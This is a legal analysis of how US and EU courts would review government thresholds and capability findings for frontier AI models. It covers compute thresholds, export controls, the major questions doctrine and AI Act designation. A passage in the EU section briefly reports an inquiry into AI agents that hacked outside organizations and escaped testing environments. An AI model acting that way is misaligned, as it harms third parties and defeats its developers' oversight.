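The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry toward national defense. Section 705 lets the government demand information it needs to carry out the act, including information for studies of whether American industry can support the military. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the act to make leading developers report their safety test results.

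That September, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent rule. Companies that planned to train a model above 10^26 operations within six months would have had to report quarterly on their training, safety tests and protection of the model's weights. BIS expected the rule to affect no more than about 15 companies.

The department's best argument was its express power to demand reports. It would probably have won, because the military was likely to use these models and needed to know whether they were dependable. A developer could still have objected that Congress had in mind occasional surveys of factories and suppliers, not permanent supervision of one technology. No court had to decide the question, because President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and BIS never finalized the rule.

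### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly limited exports of AI chips. It also required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best published model, so the license requirement would have narrowed as open models improved.

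The rule rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department restrict exports for national security reasons. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced plans to rescind it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) quotes the department's explanation that the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

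### A classified threshold

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on June 2, 2026, bases its threshold on measured capability instead of compute. It directs several agencies to develop a classified process for testing how well models can carry out cyber operations, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials. A model excellent at biology but poor at hacking would apparently not qualify.

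The order does not publicly define the term. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. A secret standard would also be hard to defend under the APA against a company that had no chance to comment on it.

But the order creates a voluntary scheme. A participating developer can ask whether its model qualifies and, if it does, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order cites no particular statute and expressly disclaims any power to create a mandatory licensing system. A developer that does not take part therefore breaks no law and would have little to challenge in court.

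The administration finalized the details in August but had not published them by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Another AI order and an industry accord followed on September 29. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president stressed working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

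Critics doubt that the scheme is really voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the June 26 launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that Axios reported government approval for a broad launch on July 8. The center is a left-leaning advocacy group, but OpenAI publicly acknowledged the request. Officials can thus delay a release without a binding threshold, and a court might never review the delay because OpenAI agreed to it.

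### Why export controls are different

Ten days after the administration signed the June order, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide. The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on a particular company without a public rule. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

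The department could move this fast because the Export Control Reform Act exempts its functions from the APA's rulemaking procedures and judicial review provisions. A developer cannot use the APA to argue that an export control is arbitrary or lacks substantial evidence. It also cannot rely directly on *Loper Bright*, which rests on one of the APA provisions that the act makes inapplicable.

Developers can still bring constitutional claims or argue that the Commerce Department acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its legal power. FedEx tried both after the department penalized it over restricted goods in customers' packages. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the case in *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020), and the D.C. Circuit affirmed in 2022. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that *ultra vires*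 review is narrow. The challenger generally has to show that the agency violated a specific statutory prohibition, not merely that it misread its powers.

That difference could decide a case like Anthropic's. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreign national, but a user who types a question sees only the answer, not the weights or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. The department might reply that rivals can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers and training another model on them. A judge would choose the better reading under the APA, but the department might win an *ultra vires* suit even if its reading were strained.

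Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23, arguing that the directive exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). The department withdrew the license requirement on June 30, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The withdrawal may have left the court with nothing to decide. The head of BIS later told Congress that the controls had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it, S&P Global (2026) reported.

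This exemption does not cover national security decisions in general. For example, the Chinese companies in the previous section could sue under the APA over the Pentagon's military list. Donohue (2026) finds that the APA applies to a growing number of national security measures and that courts have become less willing to defer on them. Export law is also limited in subject, so it might stop a developer from sending weights abroad but could hardly support a rule requiring the developer to publish a safety plan at home.

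### How the supercomputer limits aged

Export limits on supercomputers show how quickly a computing threshold can go out of date. Under a 1997 law, exporters had to notify the government before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to countries such as China and Russia. By 1999 that threshold covered Apple's Power Mac G4, an ordinary desktop computer. By 2002 officials had raised it to 190,000 MTOPS, 95 times the original.

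The 1997 law initially made each increase in the threshold wait 180 days after the president reported it to Congress, while chips kept getting faster. Raising the threshold also could not address buyers' ability to link many cheap computers together, which made the speed of a single machine an increasingly poor measure of the computing power a country could assemble. The government replaced MTOPS with a different measure in 2006.

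An AI agency authorized only to adjust a compute threshold could face a similar problem. If models gained dangerous skills mainly from extra computing time during use, no threshold based on training operations would identify those models.

### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it can claim a power of vast economic or political significance. A Supreme Court majority first used that name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act required the EPA to base limits for existing power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". In 2015 the agency decided that the best system included moving electricity production from coal to gas and renewables, a shift it expected to cut coal's share of US electricity from 38% to 27% by 2030.

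The Court ruled 6–3 that the EPA lacked that power. Chief Justice Roberts conceded that the word "system" could cover such a shift, but he required clearer authorization from Congress. He noted that the agency had found a transformative power in an old and rarely used provision, and that Congress had repeatedly declined to enact similar programs. He also doubted that Congress would have let the EPA, which has no special expertise in running the electricity grid, decide how much coal the country should burn. Justice Kagan dissented, arguing that Congress had used broad words so that the law could keep up with new circumstances.

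The doctrine had a more complicated outcome in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026). President Trump had imposed worldwide tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" imports during an emergency. The Court ruled against him 6–3, but the six justices in the majority agreed only on part of the reasoning:

| Justices | Could the president impose the tariffs? | Role of the major questions doctrine |
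|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | The doctrine supports that result |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | Ordinary interpretation is enough |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | The doctrine does not block the tariffs |

The binding holding is therefore that the power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them. Only three justices relied on the major questions doctrine. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) calls the doctrine central to the decision, which is true of Roberts's own reasoning but not of the part of the opinion that a majority joined.

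The majority's ordinary statutory interpretation may help AI developers as much as the doctrine does. It suggests that even justices who dislike the doctrine will not let a president read a distinct and far-reaching power into a general verb. A developer could make a similar argument if an agency claimed that its power to collect reports let it license models.

### Would an AI threshold be a major question?

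Suppose the Commerce Department revived its reporting rule under the Defense Production Act and added a requirement that developers get approval before releasing any model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

A developer would have a strong case against the approval requirement. AI is already important to the economy, and control over which models reach the public would affect politics too. The act dates from 1950, and its information-collection provision does not mention approving products. Congress has debated frontier AI bills without passing one, which resembles the history Roberts relied on in *West Virginia*. In a June 2026 letter, some lawmakers said that even Commerce's narrower action against Anthropic appeared to be "a significant new application of export control authorities" (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

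The department could answer that an industry's importance does not make every rule about it a major question. On the same day in January 2022, the Supreme Court blocked a vaccination-or-testing rule for about 84 million workers but allowed a vaccination requirement for about 10 million health workers. The statute behind the health rule let the government set safety conditions for hospitals that take federal money, and the government had long done so. By analogy, a rule that only required reports from 15 companies would use a power Congress had plainly granted, at modest cost. The department could also argue that the doctrine has less force in national security matters, a view Justice Kavanaugh has supported.

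A court would probably uphold the reporting duty but strike down the approval requirement. The threshold number matters less here than the duty it triggers. If the department lowered the threshold to 10^24 operations, more companies would have to file reports, but the department would be claiming the same power. A broad power to stop releases would be vulnerable to challenge even if the threshold covered only three models.

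Export controls fall in between. The Export Control Reform Act authorizes licenses, so the dispute would be over whether remote use of a model is an export. According to Rozenshtein, the House passed a bill in January 2026 to cover remote access to controlled technology because export law had not traditionally reached foreign use of American online software. A developer could cite the bill as evidence that Congress had not yet granted the power. The Commerce Department could reply that Congress may pass a bill just to remove doubt.

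Such disputes could arise even under a recent statute. The Institute for Law & AI imagines a licensing law that lets BIS set and update the "technical conditions" for a frontier model. BIS uses a compute threshold for ten years, then switches to a capability test because a new kind of system reaches the same abilities with little compute. A skeptical court might demand clearer authorization for the new test, although the original wording seems broad enough to cover it.

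### How much Congress may delegate

The major questions doctrine concerns what Congress has authorized, while the nondelegation doctrine limits what it may constitutionally authorize. A statute that gives an agency rulemaking power must contain an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking one in only two cases, both in 1935, and it once accepted an instruction to set prices that were "generally fair and equitable".

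Justice Neil Gorsuch proposed a stricter rule in his dissent in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). The law at issue let the attorney general decide whether people convicted of sex offenses before its passage had to register with the authorities. The Court upheld it, 5–3. Gorsuch, joined by Roberts and Thomas, argued that Congress must make the policy decisions itself, but may let an agency fill in details or make a rule apply only if the executive branch finds certain facts.

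The Court kept the more lenient test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecommunications companies must pay into a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service, and the FCC sets the rate needed to provide "sufficient" support. The challengers argued that Congress had to set a numerical limit on the charges. Kagan, writing for six justices including Roberts, disagreed. She reasoned that Congress had stated a general policy and set boundaries, because "sufficient" ruled out collecting too much or too little, and the statute described which services deserved support. Gorsuch dissented, joined by Thomas and Alito.

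The Court also let the FCC rely on a private company to estimate the fund's needs, because the commission kept the final decision. By the same reasoning, an AI agency could probably use private evaluators to test models if its own officials decided which models the law covered.

An AI statute need not contain a numerical threshold. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Court upheld a law that required the EPA to set air-quality limits "requisite to protect the public health" but did not specify how much pollution was too much. The Court also said that Congress must give more guidance when it delegates more power. Congress could let the EPA define "country elevators", a type of small grain-storage facility, with no guidance at all, but it had to give substantial guidance for air standards that affect the whole economy.

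A power to define "frontier model" could fall at either end of that range, depending on what happens to the models it covers:

| What Congress might enact | Under the current test | Under Gorsuch's stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| The agency defines the term with no express criteria, and developers of covered models file reports | Probably valid if the rest of the law makes its purpose clear | Uncertain |
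| The agency defines the term with no express criteria, and developers of covered models need a license | At real risk | Probably invalid |
| The agency identifies models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and their developers need a license | Probably valid | Has a good chance, because Congress chose the danger and the consequence |

Even the last version leaves some policy choices to the agency, which must decide how much help is "substantial" and where to set the cut-off on a test. *Whitman* allows such judgments. Under Gorsuch's approach, a developer could argue that choosing between a 60% and a 70% cut-off decides how much risk the public must accept, and that only Congress may make that choice. The agency would answer that Congress has already chosen which danger to prevent, and that the cut-off only helps identify the models that pose it.

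## How do EU courts review the Commission's designation decisions?

EU judges interpret the law independently, but they annul the European Commission's complex technical judgments only for a "manifest error of assessment". They can still examine the evidence closely, as in 2025, when they rejected a scientific classification of a common pigment. A company challenging a designation must often also overcome a legal presumption that applies once it crosses a numerical threshold. ByteDance, Zalando and Amazon all sued over designations based on such thresholds, and all three lost at first instance. The EU's AI Act uses a similar presumption, though no court appears to have ruled on it.

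### How the AI Act selects models

The act has extra rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". According to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, their providers (usually the developers) must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity.

A model enters this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The law presumes high-impact capabilities when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that crossing the compute threshold is sufficient but not necessary.

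The procedure in the European Commission's *Article 52* first requires the provider to notify the Commission in writing within two weeks after its model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. Since developers can estimate compute in advance, the two weeks may start before training ends.

When it notifies the Commission, the provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the provider cannot demonstrate this, the Commission must reject the arguments. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to respond.

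The definition of systemic risk in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* suggests two such arguments. It covers risks that are specific to high-impact capabilities and that significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, security and similar interests. A provider could argue that its model is well behind the most advanced ones and so lacks high-impact capabilities. It could also concede the capabilities but argue that the model cannot cause harm on that scale. The first argument should become easier to make for a model trained with close to 10^25 operations as the most advanced models improve.

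The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel, and this can bring in models below 10^25. Springflod's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* (2024) reproduces the seven criteria that the Commission must take into account:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or estimates based on cost, time or energy use
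- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmark results and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

The annex does not rank these criteria or require a minimum number of them. The European Commission says in its answers to common questions about the act that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. A designation based on either would resemble the US council's case-by-case finding about MetLife more than it would resemble applying a numerical threshold.

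A provider designated in this way can ask for reassessment after six months, but only for objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. Article 52 has no such procedure for a provider whose model falls under the compute presumption. That provider has to argue against the classification when it notifies the Commission.

The Commission can amend the compute threshold, add benchmarks and update the Annex XIII criteria by delegated act. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block such an act by objecting within three months, or six if either extends the period. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can draw on six external reports on classifying AI models, including one on training compute thresholds, coordinated by the JRC, its in-house research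 service (JRC, 2025).

### The position in December 2026

The EU's Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the 10^25 threshold unchanged. By early December, the Commission appears to have designated no model under Article 52 and published no list of models with systemic risk. Nobody appears to have sued over a classification.

Enforcement has begun, however. The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office sent its first requests for information on August 24. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions, so the office already treats some models as systemic-risk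 models.

The first lawsuit could come from the office's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents hacked outside organizations. The scientific panel contributed questions to that inquiry, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. But Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubt about whether the act covers models that escape a testing environment. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company could therefore argue that an escape during testing falls outside the law, and an EU court would decide this without deferring to the Commission.

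According to Peers (2026), the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in August 2026 under another law, the Digital Services Act (DSA). That category depends on how many people use a service, not on what its model can do.

### Taking the Commission to court

Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a company ask the General Court in Luxembourg to annul a Commission decision. The company has two months to sue, plus ten days that the court's rules add for distance. It can argue that the Commission lacked the power to act, broke an essential procedural rule, infringed EU law or misused its power. Either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

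A company needs a decision to challenge. The Commission formally designates each platform under the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), but a model above 10^25 operations falls under the AI Act's presumption automatically. A provider that only notifies the Commission may therefore have no decision to challenge, while one that submits counterarguments and loses can probably challenge the rejection. In that lawsuit, it could also use Article 277 of the treaty, which lets a party argue that the general rule behind a decision is unlawful. A court could therefore review the 10^25 threshold even though the deadline for challenging the AI Act directly passed in 2024.

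Competitors and safety groups have a harder time challenging a decision addressed to someone else, because they generally have to show that it concerns them directly and individually. Opera, which makes a web browser, sued after the Commission declined to designate Microsoft's rival browser Edge under the DMA. InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-357/24 (Opera Norway v Commission)* (2026) lists individual concern among the issues in the General Court's judgment of September 2, 2026. A safety group that thinks the Commission wrongly left a model unclassified would probably find it harder than a direct competitor to show that the decision singles it out.

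### What counts as a manifest error

When the Commission makes a complex technical, scientific or economic judgment, EU judges ask whether the evidence makes its conclusion implausible, not whether they would have reached the same one. They check the accuracy of the underlying facts and compliance with procedure more strictly. Three older cases show how much a company can still argue under these standards.

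In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a university imported an electron microscope from Japan and sought an exemption from customs duty, which was available only if no European company made an equivalent instrument. The Commission followed its expert group and decided that one did. The Court of Justice held the decision invalid because the experts lacked the necessary knowledge of chemistry, biology and geographical science, the university had no opportunity to explain its needs to them, and the Commission gave inadequate reasons. The Court reasoned that procedural safeguards matter even more when the Commission has wide discretion. These safeguards require the Commission to examine all the relevant aspects of a case carefully and impartially, hear the party concerned and explain its decision.

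An AI developer could use this reasoning if the Commission designated a biology model on the advice of experts who knew only about hacking. The court could rule on the argument without deciding how dangerous the model was.

*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) is more helpful to regulators. The Council had banned an antibiotic used to make farm animals grow faster, fearing that resistant bacteria would spread to people. An EU scientific committee had concluded that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, where much of the evidence came from. The General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, still upheld the ban. It held that institutions may take precautionary action under scientific uncertainty, but not on mere conjecture, and may depart from their experts' opinion only if they give scientific reasons of comparable quality. By analogy, if the AI Act's scientific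 panel concluded that a model was safe, the Commission could still designate it, but would need scientific reasons comparable to the panel's.

The Court of Justice reviewed predictions more closely in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005). The Commission had blocked a merger because it feared that Tetra, which dominated carton packaging, would use that position to take over the market for machines that make plastic bottles. The Court upheld the annulment of the decision. It said that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything needed to assess a complex situation, and whether it supports the conclusion. The quality of the evidence is especially important when a prediction depends on a long and uncertain chain of events.

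A designation based on what criminals might do with a model next year involves such a chain. A developer would therefore cite *Tetra Laval*, and the Commission would cite *Pfizer*. The Commission probably has the better analogy, because the AI Act, like the antibiotic ban in *Pfizer*, aims to prevent harm to the public, whereas *Tetra Laval* concerned competition. Still, the two cases differ less than their outcomes suggest, because *Pfizer* also requires evidence of a real risk.

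### Fines

EU courts have more power over fines. The AI Act gives them "unlimited jurisdiction" over its fines for general-purpose models, so they can cancel, reduce or increase the amount. The maximum is 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In 2022, for example, the General Court largely upheld the Commission's decision against Google over its Android contracts but cut the fine from €4.34 billion to €4.125 billion.

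This power covers the penalty, while ordinary Article 263 review still applies to whether the company broke the law. A developer fined for failing to notify the Commission could ask the judges to reduce the fine. It would not get a fresh trial on whether its training run had passed 10^25 operations, as it might before an American jury.

Judges can still examine the violation closely. In 2024, the General Court annulled a €1.49 billion fine over Google's AdSense contracts, which had restricted ads from rivals on publishers' websites. It said the Commission should have considered whether publishers were free to switch whenever a contract ended. On November 12, 2026, Advocate General Juliane Kokott, an independent adviser to the Court of Justice, concluded that this demanded too much, according to *The dog that did not bark (Google AdSense, C‑826/24 P)* (Schrepel, 2026). She would still reduce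 the fine if the Court agrees with her, according to *EU adviser says court was wrong to scrap Google's €1.49bn AdSense fine* (Rijo, 2026). Her opinion does not bind the Court.

### ByteDance and the gatekeeper presumption

The case closest to a dispute over the AI Act concerns TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The DMA imposes duties on "gatekeepers", companies with a significant impact on the EU market that provide an important gateway between businesses and consumers and hold a lasting position. The law presumes that a company qualifies if it meets three numerical tests:

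| What the law presumes | Test |
|---|---|
| Significant impact | At least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover in each of the last three years, or a market value of €75 billion, with the same service in at least three EU countries |
| Important gateway | At least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| Lasting position | Both user thresholds met in each of the last three years |

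TikTok had 125 million EU users in 2022. ByteDance accepted in court that it met the tests, but argued that they gave a misleading picture. It pointed out that its EU turnover was below €7.5 billion, that its market value came mostly from China, and that TikTok's users were also on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission rejected these arguments without opening a market investigation, the procedure for examining a rebuttal in more depth.

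The General Court (2024) upheld the designation in July 2024. It accepted ByteDance's point that a company may use non-numerical evidence, as long as it relates directly to the presumption. But the DMA requires arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The court read "manifestly" to mean with a "high degree of plausibility", and held that doubts were not enough.

As Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small* explains, the court found that the Commission had wrongly called ByteDance's low EU turnover irrelevant. The Commission also had not told ByteDance, before deciding, that it believed the company had an "ecosystem" of connected services. ByteDance still lost because its evidence on turnover was too weak and the Commission's other reasons were sufficient without the ecosystem claim.

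The court also refused to consider rebuttal evidence that ByteDance had not first given to the Commission. EU courts usually accept such evidence more readily in antitrust cases, and Wolters Kluwer criticizes the restriction. Its effect resembles that of the American rule limiting review to the administrative record.

ByteDance has appealed, and at the hearing in May 2026 its lawyer told the Court of Justice that 70% to 80% of TikTok users also used other platforms. The Commission's lawyer replied that some groups of users could still depend on TikTok, according to Foo (2026), in *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*. In October, Advocate General Andrea Biondi proposed dismissing the appeal and kept the "high degree of plausibility" standard. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, calls that standard stricter than ByteDance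 wanted but looser than the near-certainty that the DMA's wording might suggest. The opinion covers only part of the appeal, and the Court has not yet ruled.

Companies have had more success before the Commission. It accepted Samsung's arguments about its browser without an investigation. After investigating, it decided not to designate Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising services or Apple's iMessage. Since strong rebuttals tend to succeed at that stage, the cases that reach court may be weaker than average.

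Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^25 operations in 2027, and the model performs about as well as the best models of 2025. *ByteDance* suggests that the company should send its benchmark comparisons, expert opinions and usage data with its notification, because a court may refuse to consider them later. The standard of proof is less clear. The AI Act repeats the DMA's "sufficiently substantiated arguments" and "exceptionally" but omits "manifestly", so the company could argue for a lighter standard. The Commission could reply that the company must "demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk, which sounds stricter. The AI Act also has no equivalent to the DMA's market investigation, so a company with a plausible but incomplete case may get no second stage in which to develop it.

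### Zalando and Amazon

The DSA has a simpler threshold. The Commission designates online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. Designated services must assess and reduce the risks they create for society.

Zalando, a German fashion retailer that also lets other merchants sell on its site, disputed the Commission's count of its users. About 83 million people used the site each month, but Zalando argued that only those who saw information from outside merchants counted under the law. It estimated their number at about 30 million, based on those merchants' share of sales. In *Zalando v Commission* (September 2025), the General Court upheld the designation. It held that the Commission could count all 83 million users because Zalando could not show which of them had seen only its own products.

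AI developers that keep poor records could have a similar problem. A company might claim that a third of the operations on its computing cluster went to unrelated experiments. If its logs did not distinguish those operations from training, the Commission would have a good argument for counting every operation.

Amazon challenged the threshold itself, arguing that online stores do not pose the same risks as social networks and that the rules violated its fundamental rights, including its freedom to conduct a business. In *Amazon EU v Commission* (November 2025), the General Court accepted that the duties interfered with that freedom but found the interference justified. The legislature had broad discretion and could reasonably conclude that a marketplace with over 45 million users might expose many people to illegal or dangerous goods. Zalando and Amazon both said they would appeal.

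A developer who argued that 10^25 was the wrong number would probably lose for the same reason. The developer would need evidence that the threshold was clearly unsuitable for identifying models that may pose systemic risks, not just that 3 × 10^25 would be better.

### Cases the Commission lost

The Commission lost when it used the wrong legal instrument. The DSA charges very large platforms for their supervision, and the fees depend partly on how many users they have. The Commission set out its method for counting users in decisions addressed to individual companies. In September 2025, the General Court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the method was an essential part of the fee calculation and belonged in a delegated act. The court did not find that the method gave wrong results, and it let the decisions stay in effect for up to 12 months while the Commission corrected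 the problem.

The AI Act could produce a similar dispute over how to count operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how providers should estimate training compute. Suppose a company used 8 × 10^24 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^24 to generate artificial training data for it. The model crosses the threshold only if both count. The act's preamble includes generating such data in the total, but a preamble is not binding by itself. The company could argue that the Commission cannot settle the question through guidelines, particularly because Article 53 lets the Commission adopt delegated acts on methods for measuring compute.

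The Commission could reasonably point out that Article 53 concerns the technical documentation that providers must keep, and that it permits a delegated act without requiring one. The guidelines also do not bind anyone, whereas the fee decisions did. A court might interpret "computation used for its training" itself. However, the Commission would plainly need a delegated act to change the 10^25 figure.

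The titanium dioxide case concerned the scientific assessment itself. The Commission had classified certain powder forms of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled. It followed an opinion from the European Chemicals Agency's risk committee, which relied on a study in which rats developed lung tumors. One question was whether the rats had inhaled so much dust that it overloaded their lungs, in which case the tumors might be weak evidence about the substance itself. The committee calculated the overload using the density of individual particles. But the particles form clumps with empty space inside, so the same weight takes up more room in the lungs.

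The General Court annulled the classification in 2022 because the committee had overlooked this and so had not considered all the relevant factors. France and the Commission appealed. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta thought the lower court had gone too far into the science, but the Court of Justice upheld the annulment on August 1, 2025.

This ruling is probably the most useful one for a developer contesting a capability finding. If the Commission relied on a hacking test without considering that solutions had leaked into the model's training data, the developer could argue that the leak, like the space between the particles in this case, was a relevant factor that the Commission had ignored.

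### Do EU courts defer more than American ones?

The two systems compare roughly as follows:

| Question | EU court reviewing the Commission | US court reviewing a federal agency |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the law means? | The court | The court, which must respect the limits of any power Congress delegated |
| Who has the burden of proof? | The provider, to rebut the presumption above 10^25 operations; the Commission must support a designation on its own initiative | The company must show that a rule or finding is unlawful; the government must prove a violation in a penalty trial |
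| How closely do judges examine technical findings? | For manifest error, with a stricter check of the underlying facts | For arbitrariness or a lack of substantial evidence |
| Can a company attack the threshold? | Yes, even one in legislation, for example as disproportionate | A threshold in a statute only on constitutional grounds; an agency's threshold also under the APA |
| Can the court suspend the decision early? | Yes, but it rarely does | Yes, with mixed results |
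| What happens if the company wins? | Annulment, which the court can delay; the court can also change a fine | Vacatur, or a return to the agency, sometimes with the decision left in force |

*Loper Bright* brought US review of agencies' legal interpretations closer to that of EU courts, which never adopted anything like *Chevron* deference. Commission guidelines may persuade EU judges but cannot bind them. Courts in both systems are more lenient when a dispute is about applying a term to complicated facts than when it is about what the term means.

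The words "manifest error" suggest very weak review of those facts. The Commission's three wins over designations seem consistent with that but hardly test it, because none of the courts had to defer to a contested scientific finding. ByteDance accepted that it met the thresholds, and Amazon mainly attacked the legislation. Zalando disputed a figure but lost largely because it could not separate its own users.

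EU judges reviewed such a finding in the titanium dioxide case, where they examined a density calculation and annulled the result. That review does not seem more deferential than the D.C. Circuit's *DJI* decision, which let the Pentagon infer from a news article that a company was receiving state aid. US courts also say they defer most to predictions at the frontiers of science, whereas under *Tetra Laval* an uncertain prediction needs better evidence. These few cases from different fields cannot show which system is stricter overall, but they give little support to the idea that EU courts generally defer more on technical questions.

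The claim is stronger for procedural mistakes. The Commission had not warned ByteDance about one of its conclusions, but the General Court upheld the designation because the remaining reasons were enough to support it. Hesai, by contrast, won its due process claim without having to show that the procedural failure had affected the outcome, although it stayed on the Pentagon's list.

EU courts are also more reluctant than American courts to suspend a decision while a case continues. The company must show an arguable case and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm, and the judge weighs the competing interests. Financial loss alone usually fails this test. The courts refused suspensions to Pfizer in 1999 and to ByteDance in February 2024. In September 2023, a judge suspended Amazon's duty to publish a searchable archive of advertisements, but six months later the vice-president of the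 Court of Justice reversed that order, reasoning that the delay could undermine the DSA's aims for years. American results are less predictable, as Xiaomi's early win and the two opposite orders in Anthropic's cases show.

Much of the Commission's advantage comes from legislation. Lawmakers set a threshold of 10^25 operations, presumed that models above it have high-impact capabilities, and made the company prove that its model was an exception. A judge who enforces that arrangement is applying the law as written, not deferring to the Commission's expertise. The advantage is much smaller when the Commission designates a model below the threshold, because the presumption does not apply and the Commission must support its conclusion with evidence under Annex XIII.

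A developer may care more about how quickly the court rules than about the standard of review. The General Court can expedite a case, and Macfarlanes' *First DMA ruling EU court upholds ByteDance's gatekeeper designation* explains that it did so for ByteDance because the issues were new and the alleged harm was urgent. ByteDance got its first judgment eight months after suing. More than three years after the designation, it was still waiting for the Court of Justice to decide its appeal, and TikTok had been subject to the gatekeeper rules for most of that time.

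## How could a statute be written so that capability findings survive challenge?

Congress can make a capability finding much harder to overturn by stating in the statute who defines a dangerous model, what evidence is enough and which court hears challenges. Existing American statutes offer precedents for each of these provisions. Each also has a drawback, usually that a mistaken finding lasts longer or that the agency takes on a duty a challenger can accuse it of neglecting. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, uses several such provisions to protect emergency orders aimed at single models but few to protect its general threshold.

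### Power to define, and criteria for using it

The most valuable clause lets a named official define "frontier model" or "dangerous capability" by regulation. The overtime law has such a clause, and the Labor Department's salary test survived in *Mayfield* because of it. An AI statute should also list the measures the official may use, such as training compute, test results and any later measure that predicts harm better. Otherwise a developer could argue that the power to update a compute figure does not include the power to replace it with a different measure.

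A law that requires licenses might be unconstitutional if it lets an agency define the law's terms with too little guidance. Listing criteria that the agency must consider provides that guidance. Under the Controlled Substances Act, the government must consider eight factors before it permanently restricts a drug, including the drug's potential for abuse, the state of scientific knowledge and the risk to public health. An AI law could similarly require an agency to consider how much a model adds to what is already public, how many people it could harm and how reliable the tests are.

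Every criterion that a statute requires an agency to consider is a possible ground for a lawsuit. In *Public Citizen v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2004), the D.C. Circuit vacated a rule on truck drivers' working hours because the agency had not considered the drivers' health, as the statute required. Drafters can reduce this risk by making only two or three criteria mandatory and letting the agency decide which others matter.

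### Default numbers and presumptions

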